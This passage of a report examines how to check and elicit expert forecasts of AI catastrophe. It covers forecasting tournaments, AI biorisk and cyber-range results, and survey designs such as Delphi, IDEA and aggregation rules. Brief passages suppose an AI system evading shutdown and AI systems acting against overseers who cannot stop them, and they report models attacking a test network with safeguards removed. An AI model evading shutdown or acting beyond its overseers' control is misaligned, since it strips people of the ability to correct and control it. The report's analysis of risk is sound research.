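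This helps explain how both verdicts can be right. Panels tend to rate a risk higher after it has been in the news, so ratings from 2012 should match the events of 2000 to 2012 quite well, especially if small events count. The same ratings could be a poor guide to later large shocks. The 2018 paper, which Szymanski also co-wrote, is more cautious than the earlier one. It states that crowds often estimate relative probabilities adequately but are usually less precise about absolute ones.

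Niu, Korniss and Szymanski (2019) point out in *Supervised Learning of the Global Risk Network Activation from Media Event Reports* that few studies have tried to validate the Forum's risk networks. They built a second network of 29 risks from news events on Wikipedia and compared its links with those drawn by the Forum's experts. The experts had linked 170 pairs of risks, the Wikipedia events linked 224, and 121 pairs appeared in both. Because 29 risks form only 406 possible pairs, two unrelated networks of these sizes would share about 94 links by chance (170 × 224 / 406). The two networks therefore shared about 27 more links than expected by chance, though the comparison covers only the connections between risks and not their likelihood.

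These studies offer little help in judging AI's rank. The 2013 list did not include AI. Its closest items were the unforeseen consequences of nanotechnology and of new life science technologies, which later lists dropped as separate items. Niu and colleagues say that most of the dropped technological risks had not yet occurred. Past events can only suggest a low probability for something that has never happened, even if it is about to happen.

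### Forecasts of AI progress

Unlike the Forum's surveys, the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 produced forecasts that can be checked against later events. By 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 questions on AI, climate technology, and biological and nuclear weapons. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that participants had assigned to results that AI later achieved. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

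| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every item. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% receives a Brier penalty of 0.95 and the other group's 8.6% receives 0.84. The maximum penalty is 1, and an uninformed guess of 50% would have received 0.25.

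The experts did forecast better on the four AI questions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Rapid progress in language models drove all four results, so anyone who foresaw it would have done well on each. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where they were less accurate than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may have expected more from new technology in general and happened to be right about AI.

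Across the 38 questions, neither group was significantly more accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules tend to predict well. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend.

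Earlier results for AI tests look similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, and superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated it most. Steinhardt's own forecasts and the crowd forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated.

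Forecasts of other measures have often been too high. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated computing power, measures of research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. It adds that some of these measures may have little to do with AI progress. Still, AI may be improving faster on tests than people expect while affecting the world more slowly than they expect.

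### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Accuracy on those questions therefore gives little reason to put more weight on the views of either the forecasters most worried about AI catastrophe or those least worried. However, the accuracy score combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so it is a rough measure of how well anyone understands AI.

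A comparison limited to AI had a similar result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better on questions about 2025, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about what happens once the scores are high, which is what the groups in the institute's earlier projects disagreed about.

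Neither result makes the superforecasters' low estimates of AI catastrophe more credible. The main reason to prefer their forecasts was their record on other subjects, and on AI progress they did worse than the experts. They underestimated AI test scores, but inferring from this that they also underestimate the risk of extinction requires an argument that high scores lead to extinction, and no resolved question tests that. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

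### AI and biological risk

Biology is a useful test case because researchers have measured both how well AI does on an exam and whether it helps people in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The experts' median estimate was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in virus experiments.

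Most participants expected AI to reach that standard after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperform human experts on the test.

The estimates of risk are much harder to check. Suppose a reader trusts the forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% equally, and a year passes without an epidemic. That result had a 99.7% chance under the lower forecast and a 98.5% chance under the higher one, so the reader's confidence in the lower forecast should rise only from 50% to 50.3%. It would take about 190 such years to favour the lower forecast by ten to one, while a single epidemic would favour the higher one by five to one.

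Test scores also turned out to be a poor guide to how much AI models help in practice. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran with 153 novices. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

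| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five people without AI and four with it. Such small numbers cannot rule out a modest benefit, but they don't fit the large benefit the median forecaster expected. This time the superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, although the forecasting groups were also small. Specialists may have underestimated how hard their routine work is for beginners.

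After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the earlier study, the median expert had said that AI success on the virology test would raise the risk fivefold, to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group after AI had succeeded, and that group's median before seeing the results was still only 0.3%. Its members may have trusted safeguards more, or the test less, than the first group did.

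The trial tested novices in mid-2025, so its result does not apply to trained biologists or to the models of December 2026. Forecasters expected AI to help more in later repetitions of the trial.

### AI's low two-year ranks

The Forum's panel ranked AI 29th for severity over the next two years in the 2024 edition and 31st in the 2025 edition. The first period ended in about January 2026, and the second ends in a few weeks. AI has become far more capable in that time, but that alone does not show that either rank was wrong, because the panel was ranking severity.

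AI models became much better at cyberattacks during 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat even the small, weakly defended network used by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. On 1 December, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The institute had secured this one and had not deliberately planted a way in. The two OpenAI models still compromised it without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model.

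This demonstrated a capability but caused no harm. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. To do comparable damage to a real target, an attacker would need a model without working safeguards, and the target's defenders would have to fail to stop it. The biology trial shows that such extra steps can make a large difference, but the gap between capability and harm may be smaller for hacking, which requires no skilled laboratory work.

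Evidence of actual harm is more modest. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove they caused it. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026) that the companion service Character.AI had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it. These harms are serious but small compared with the wars and disasters on the Forum's list.

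Overlap between items on the list makes the rankings harder to compare with later events. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2025* listed cyber espionage and warfare separately from AI and ranked it 5th over a two-year horizon. If an AI system had crippled a country's hospitals in 2026, defenders of the ranking could have cited the event as evidence that the panel was right about cyber warfare, while critics could have cited it as evidence that the panel ranked AI too low. The same edition also warned against complacency about AI, so the Forum's text again expressed more concern about AI than its panel's ranking did.

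Events would show that 31st place was too low if AI had done more harm in 2025 and 2026 than many of the 30 risks ranked above it, but there is no apparent evidence that it did. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still treated an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage as a future possibility. An event that killed 50 people would not show that AI was ranked too low, because wars and storms regularly kill far more. A single event that caused $100 billion in damage would be much stronger evidence.

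A rank can also be wrong even if no catastrophe follows. Suppose the true chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity within the two years had been 1%. The expected toll would have been 8 million deaths, enough to justify a place near the top, yet there would have been a 99% chance of no such catastrophe. Its absence therefore doesn't show that the panel ranked AI correctly. To show that the panel was wrong, critics would need evidence of the danger at the time, such as an attack that failed only by luck. They would also have to judge respondents by what the respondents could have known when they answered.

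By that standard, the December cyber result is weak evidence against the older ranks. It came after the first period had ended and almost two years after the Forum published the 2025 edition. It matters more for the January 2026 edition, which placed AI 30th for a period that runs to January 2028, and for the ten-year rankings, where AI was already near the top. A fair test of the 2026 rank requires deciding now how to measure harm and how many of the 29 higher-ranked risks AI must overtake for the rank to count as wrong. The panel's next ratings may not reflect the December result, because respondents finished answering in September if the Forum kept to last year's schedule.

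## How to ask experts about catastrophic AI risk

Nobody can check the Forum's severity ratings against events, and a change of panel, wording or time horizon can move AI many places in the ranking. An organiser estimating catastrophic AI risk can avoid most of these faults, but no method can make up for the lack of past AI catastrophes. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, describe expert elicitation as a tool for making critical decisions when data are missing or uninformative. They add that organisers usually have to balance best practice against practical limits.

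### Writing the question

A good question specifies an event, a threshold of harm and a deadline. For its May and June 2026 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Organisers who use this threshold should count only deaths that AI caused, because ordinary causes kill roughly 4% of the world's population every five years.

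The threshold for a catastrophe can greatly change the answer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), LEAP's experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe of that size by 2030. Their other forecasts imply a chance of about 16% by 2031 for an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. If a survey asks only about "adverse outcomes", some respondents may have one of these events in mind, while others think of something else.

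Respondents should give an event's probability and its severity separately. The Forum's phrase "likely impact" combines them. One way to separate them is to ask how likely a catastrophe is, and then how bad it would be if it happened. Someone who gives a 2% chance of a catastrophe, and a 25% chance that it would end in extinction, has given extinction a 0.5% chance. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), experts instead divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for each AI risk, so a person who expected little harm could still put 5 points on the worst level.

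A survey should ask about several deadlines, with each period including the earlier ones. The chance of a catastrophe by 2050 cannot be lower than the chance by 2030, so an online form can flag inconsistent answers immediately. Cumulative periods also prevent respondents from taking "ten years" to mean conditions in the tenth year, as some of the Forum's respondents may have done. The answers also show when people expect the danger. The LEAP experts gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, which works out at between 0.06 and 0.09 percentage points a year in each period. As a group, they apparently don't expect the danger to be concentrated in one period.

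Asking for percentages can inflate estimates of small risks, while asking for "1 in X" with very rare examples can shrink them several hundred thousandfold, as the institute's survey of the public showed. A reasonable compromise is to let respondents type "1 in X", show them the matching percentage, and offer reference risks spread evenly from common to rare. Dice rolls work well as reference risks because people don't dread them, and each extra six required makes the outcome six times as unlikely. Nobody has shown that this format is the best, so organisers should give a random half of the panel different examples and publish both sets of results.

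Organisers who want to know how a catastrophe might happen also need categories of causes that don't overlap. Saeri and colleagues used 24 categories, and an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits at least two of them. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" and 21.0% for "weapons and cyberattacks". If all the categories described the same event, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%. If 18 of them were independent and had a 10% chance each, the chance would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The researchers did not assess this combined probability, and warn against inferring a high one from the separate figures.

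An organiser can prevent causes from overlapping by listing them in a fixed order and telling respondents to choose the first that applies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the routes to such catastrophes and is one possible source of categories. Respondents should give the total probability before they divide it among the causes, because people tend to judge an event more likely when a survey breaks it into parts.

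### A model question beside the Forum's

The table sets the GRPS item, in slightly condensed form, beside a question that follows these rules.

| Part | GRPS item | Model question |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies": negative consequences of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies | An AI catastrophe occurs if, within five years or less, at least 10% of the people alive at the start die from an event that would not have killed them without the use or actions of an AI system. |
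| Question | How severe is the likely impact over two years? Over ten years? | What is the probability that an AI catastrophe will have occurred by the end of 2028? 2030? 2036? 2050? 2100? |
| Answer | A rating from 1 (low) to 7 (high) | "1 in ___" for each date; the form shows the percentage. For comparison: a coin lands tails, 1 in 2; two dice both show six, 1 in 36; four dice, 1 in 1,296; six dice, 1 in 46,656; eight dice, 1 in 1.7 million. |
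| Uncertainty | Not asked | What are the lowest and highest probabilities for 2050 that you would consider reasonable? |
| Severity | Not asked separately | Suppose an AI catastrophe occurs by 2100. What is the probability that it kills at least half of humanity? That it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive? |
| Cause | Not asked | Divide 100 points among these causes, choosing the first that applies: (1) people deliberately used AI to kill on a large scale; (2) AI systems acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who could not stop them; (3) an AI system failed or misled people by accident; (4) other. |
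| Reasons | Not asked | What is the main reason for your answer? What could happen before 2030 that would at least double your estimate, or halve it? |

The 2028 and 2036 deadlines roughly match the Forum's two-year and ten-year periods, so readers could compare the answers with AI's ranks. The question covers only deaths. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future without anyone dying, so that outcome needs a separate question. That question would have to define clearly what counts as losing control, which is much harder than specifying a death toll.

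### The design of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A precise question still produces a misleading answer if the wrong people respond. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the most careful attempt so far to choose suitable respondents. The researchers began with the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, and listed candidates in four groups: computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, and policy researchers. They found these candidates through sources including citation records, conference papers, lists of contributors to leading AI models, and staff lists of research institutes.

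By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one of the first three surveys. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the organisers report separately. Only about 280 of the roughly 4,000 experts on the main recruitment lists took part, or 7%.

The respondents differed from the people on the original lists in ways that could matter for AI risk.

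| Characteristic | Original lists | Respondents | Respondents after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Work at a leading AI laboratory | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Live in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average experience | 14 years | 12 years | 13 years |

The organisers corrected for this with raking, a standard method in opinion polling that adjusts respondents' weights for one characteristic at a time until the panel matches the original lists. If ties to effective altruism were the only difference, each respondent with such ties would count as half a person (14/28) and everyone else as about 1.2 people (86/72). The weighting barely changed the results, but it cannot correct for differences that nobody measured, such as earlier worry about AI.

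Each monthly survey has five or six questions, with background data and detailed rules for deciding the outcome. For uncertain quantities, respondents give a median forecast and a range they think has a 50% chance of containing the answer. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the organisers award extra prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations. The explanations help readers see whether people who gave the same number agree in other ways.

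Murphy and colleagues also report how much the experts disagree and how uncertain they are individually, neither of which a median alone would show. On one question, a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%. Across the questions that allowed people to express uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation and individuals' own uncertainty for the rest.

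LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can separate changes of opinion from changes in membership. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) describes how people join, skip rounds and return in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which can change the combined forecast even when nobody has learned anything new. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a LEAP question about AI's impact by 2040 and compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who had responded both times. On a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The Forum could publish the same comparison for people who respond in consecutive years.

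### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

LEAP's members answer alone, whereas experts in a Delphi study answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the repeated rounds let people correct misunderstandings. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 2001 review found that Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and about as accurate in two.

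*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) notes three weaknesses of the Delphi method: organisers influence the result when they summarise the panel's answers, studies define consensus inconsistently, and the conditions experts attach to their opinions often get lost. Panellists can also move towards the majority view because it is the majority view. If organisers publish the first and last rounds side by side, readers can see how much of the agreement came from the procedure.

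Some Delphi studies, called Policy Delphis, look for the main disagreements among experts rather than aiming for agreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports one with 29 European AI experts in mid-2024. Its organisers used the first round to find the issues that divided the panel most, including the risks of AI and the gaps in European regulation. Few people from industry took part, so the study provides little evidence of how AI companies see those issues.

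The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", combines Delphi's private answers with open discussion. Experts first study the question and answer alone. They then see one another's answers, discuss why they differ and privately give a second estimate. The organiser averages the second estimates, without requiring the experts to agree on a group answer.

When estimating a quantity, such as the number of people harmed by AI-assisted fraud, experts first give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best estimate, and finally their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Thinking about both extremes first discourages them from fixing on one number and giving too narrow a range. For the probability of a single event, the protocol leaves out the confidence question.

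The evidence for IDEA is good, though it comes from other subjects. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people in eight groups forecast 14 measurements and events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The combined judgments almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion improved them further. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, five groups of five judged whether 25 social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies, and were right on 84% of them. In both cases the participants had similar past events to draw on, which nobody has for an AI catastrophe.

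### Cooke's classical model

IDEA normally gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who prove reliable on test questions, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. For each question, experts give a median estimate, a lower bound that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, and an upper bound that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

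These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The organiser calculates it by summing s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals, where s is the actual share of true answers in each interval and p is the expected share, then multiplying the sum by twice the number of questions and looking up the result in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

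Suppose two experts answer 20 questions. For Anna, the true answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 times in the four intervals, exactly as expected, so her calibration score is 1. For Ben, they fall 3, 7, 7 and 3 times. Six answers fall in his two outer intervals instead of the expected two, so his score is about 0.10.

The second score, for information, is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow compared with the full range of plausible answers. It stops experts from scoring well overall by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and can exclude anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen minimum. If Anna's information score is 1 and Ben's is 2, their products are 1 and about 0.21. Anna therefore gets 83% of the weight and Ben gets 17%, despite his narrower ranges, because his calibration is poor.

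Hemming, in *The IDEA protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, considers performance weighting alongside IDEA and cites a large test of the weighting by Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke (2017). Colson and Cooke chose the weights using 80% of the test questions in each of 33 studies and checked them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies.

It is hard to choose good test questions about AI. An organiser could ask about cybercrime losses or next year's benchmark scores, but accuracy on short-range questions has so far shown almost no relationship to people's estimates of risk by 2100. Nobody knows whether the people who answer such questions accurately also have the best long-range judgment. Cooke's weights are therefore better suited to the near-term parts of a forecast than to the chance of an AI catastrophe.

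### Conditional trees

Organisers can connect near-term and long-term forecasts with a conditional tree. A respondent estimates the chance of an early event, then the chance of a catastrophe with and without it. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that an AI system will evade shutdown by 2030, and puts the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 13% if that happens and 3% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate of the risk must be 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3%, or 5%. If they said 1% earlier in the survey, they need to change at least one answer.

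LEAP's results pass a rough version of this check. In the first surveys, experts on average gave a 28% chance to slow AI progress by 2030, 23% to rapid progress and the remaining 49% to moderate progress. The panel later put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress and 5% overall. These figures are consistent if the risk with moderate progress is about 4.4%, which is between the risks for slow and rapid progress, as it should be. The check is rough because it mixes averages with medians and the surveys were almost a year apart.

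A tree also shows which early events are worth watching. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP to forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median forecast for 2028 was $35 billion if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. The actual figure will be some evidence about which scenario is occurring, although fraud can rise for many other reasons.

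In a long chain of steps, the overall chance depends heavily on the estimate for each step. Seven steps with a 50% chance each give an overall chance of 0.8%, while seven steps at 80% give 21%. Respondents can underestimate the overall chance if they forget that each step assumes all the earlier ones have already happened, or if they consider only one route to disaster. Nobody knows yet whether trees make forecasts of AI catastrophe more accurate, but they make it easier to find the step at which two people disagree.

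### Rewards when nobody can check the answer

Organisers cannot pay people for an accurate forecast of human extinction. Under reciprocal scoring, they instead pay forecasters for accurately predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. This gives forecasters a reason to study the question carefully and report what they conclude, if careful study is the best way to predict the other group's median. The institute's 2022 tournament used a version of this method.

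In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring in some real cases, including forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. But they doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the true risk of extinction from AI. They also point out that forecasters can now look up the tournament's published medians and repeat them. Asking about new thresholds and deadlines would make copying harder but would not make the forecasts better informed.

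The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards honesty without needing a correct answer. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. People earn points if their answer is more common than the panel predicted. Suppose 40% of a panel puts the risk above 1%, but members on average predicted that only 25% would. Everyone who chose "above 1%" earns ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47 points, and everyone else loses 0.22. People also earn points for predicting the split accurately.

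This works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately believes the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than other people expect, so answering honestly gives them the best chance of earning points. In a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec, this incentive led more respondents to admit to questionable research practices. The method could also help on an AI panel if employees of AI companies hesitate to give high estimates, or if safety researchers hesitate to give low ones. However, it rewards sincere answers whether or not they are correct, and it needs a large panel.

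### Combining the answers

After collecting experts' answers, organisers have to choose how to combine them. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes behavioural methods, in which the group agrees on a single estimate, from mathematical ones, in which a formula combines the individual estimates. The choice of formula can change the result considerably. For example, forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 20% have a mean of about 7% but a median of 1%.

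The mean of the three forecasts is 7.0% and the median is 1%. A third way to combine them uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The forecasts have odds of 0.0010, 0.0101 and 0.25. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives odds of 0.0136, or a probability of 1.3%. The table also shows what happens if one person's forecast becomes more extreme.

| Method | Original forecasts | If the lowest were 0.0001% | If the highest were 90% |
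|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | 7.0% | 30.4% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 0.14% | 4.3% |

The mean is right if each forecaster is equally likely to have the correct view. It suits decisions based on expected loss, but here the highest forecast accounts for 95% of the mean. The median is appropriate if extreme answers are more likely to be mistakes than warnings. The geometric mean of odds gives a tenfold difference near zero the same weight as a tenfold difference higher up, so one very confident sceptic can lower the result by a factor of ten. If anyone answers 0%, the result is zero whatever the other answers are.

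For a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, the mean implies 56 million expected deaths and the median 8 million. Forecasters and researchers differ in how they combine estimates. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, used a geometric mean to combine estimates of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for an accidental biological or chemical disaster into 2.6%. A simple mean would have given 4.3%. In a discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one participant defended the geometric mean of odds as a default for AI risk but accepted that there was a reasonable case for the simple mean. Murphy and colleagues normally report medians, but they use means when people divide 100% among scenarios, because separate medians might not add up to 100%.

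No formula can show which forecaster is right, but an organiser can publish every anonymous answer, with each group's mean and median, so readers can see how much of the headline figure comes from a few people.

### Recent estimates of AI risk

Organisers have used several of these methods since 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is among the largest, with 272 experts from 37 countries and three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

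AI systems now make forecasts too. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median of forecasts from four leading AI models. Two months earlier, a model had matched superforecasters on the institute's own test.

| Organiser | Respondents | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | AI experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, through "dangerous capabilities" | 21.5% within five years |
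| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP), spring 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (AIRO), September 2026 | Four AI models | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |

The gap between 21.5% and 0.3% comes largely from different definitions of catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe in the Delphi study even if nobody dies. In its questions about smaller incidents, AIRO treats $220 billion as equivalent to 100,000 deaths. At that rate, a million deaths would correspond to $2.2 trillion, 22 times the Delphi study's financial threshold. The Delphi study also reports means, which give more weight to the highest estimates than LEAP's medians do.

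AIRO's higher figures for 2050 and 2100 are harder to interpret. The models may reason better than the experts, or they may be repeating the worries of people who write about AI risk. Their estimates for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%. Companies that build AI trained all four models, and the models may share errors, so they should not count as four independent experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked conditional questions in its 2025 study of AI and epidemics, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Participants estimated how the risk would change with different safeguards in place. Governments can use these forecasts, unlike a ranking, to estimate how much a particular safeguard would help.

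### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction from AI should not inform public policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and thousands of observed impacts. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither a comparable record nor a reliable theory, so they can rely only on personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower.

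A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster judges rare disasters accurately either, because people who overestimate these risks could also have excellent records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%, and so exaggerates every smaller risk. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first forecaster scores better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

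They also think that scoring rules push estimates up, since a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens can receive an infinite penalty. This argument is less convincing. Someone torn equally between 0.01% and 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505%. That is about 50 times the lower figure and half the higher one, but it is an honest summary of their beliefs.

The objection is strongest when a policy is expensive and its value depends on the exact risk estimate. If a measure removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, it saves 80,000 expected lives when the risk is 0.1% and 16 million when it is 20%. A cheap measure could be worthwhile at either figure, so the disagreement would not matter much. But the disagreement could determine whether to ban the release of powerful open models, one of the expensive policies the critics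 have in mind. Governments owe the people who bear those costs a better justification than a panel's median estimate. The same uncertainty also means that officials cannot cite a low estimate as proof that AI is safe.

Narayanan is also one of LEAP's many co-authors. This is consistent with the essay, because the essay accepts AI risk forecasting as an academic activity and most of LEAP's questions concern events that people will be able to check.

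Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, objects to the habit of exchanging single-number estimates of the probability of doom. An accurate forecast can still miss what matters. He repeats a story about a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave no serious thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops. A panel that agreed on a 2% risk from AI could likewise miss where the danger would come from. That is a good reason to ask experts what might cause a catastrophe and why they think so. Ranges and rounded figures also help, since "between 0.1% and 5%" implies much less precision than "1.3%".

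Harford sees more value in forecasts of smaller disasters, because people can observe these disasters and may learn something from them about larger ones. Such forecasts are useful for checking trends, but a panel could predict fraud and accidents very well and still be wrong about extinction, which might happen in a completely different way.

### Keeping busy experts on the panel

The experts whose opinions organisers most want can drop out of a demanding survey. The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, but by only 4% between the second and third. In the Delphi study, 79% of the experts completed all three rounds. Its organisers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, so experts had to change only the ones they wanted to.

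Prominence alone does not seem to deter experts from joining LEAP. The top-cited computer scientists who joined averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 among those invited. People at leading AI laboratories were much less likely to take part, perhaps because they are too busy, are bound by confidentiality or consider $167 a survey too little. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each LEAP survey, so an organiser could offer people at these laboratories a shorter form with only the five probabilities and one sentence of explanation. The remaining questions could go to random subsets of the panel.

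### What a broad survey still does better

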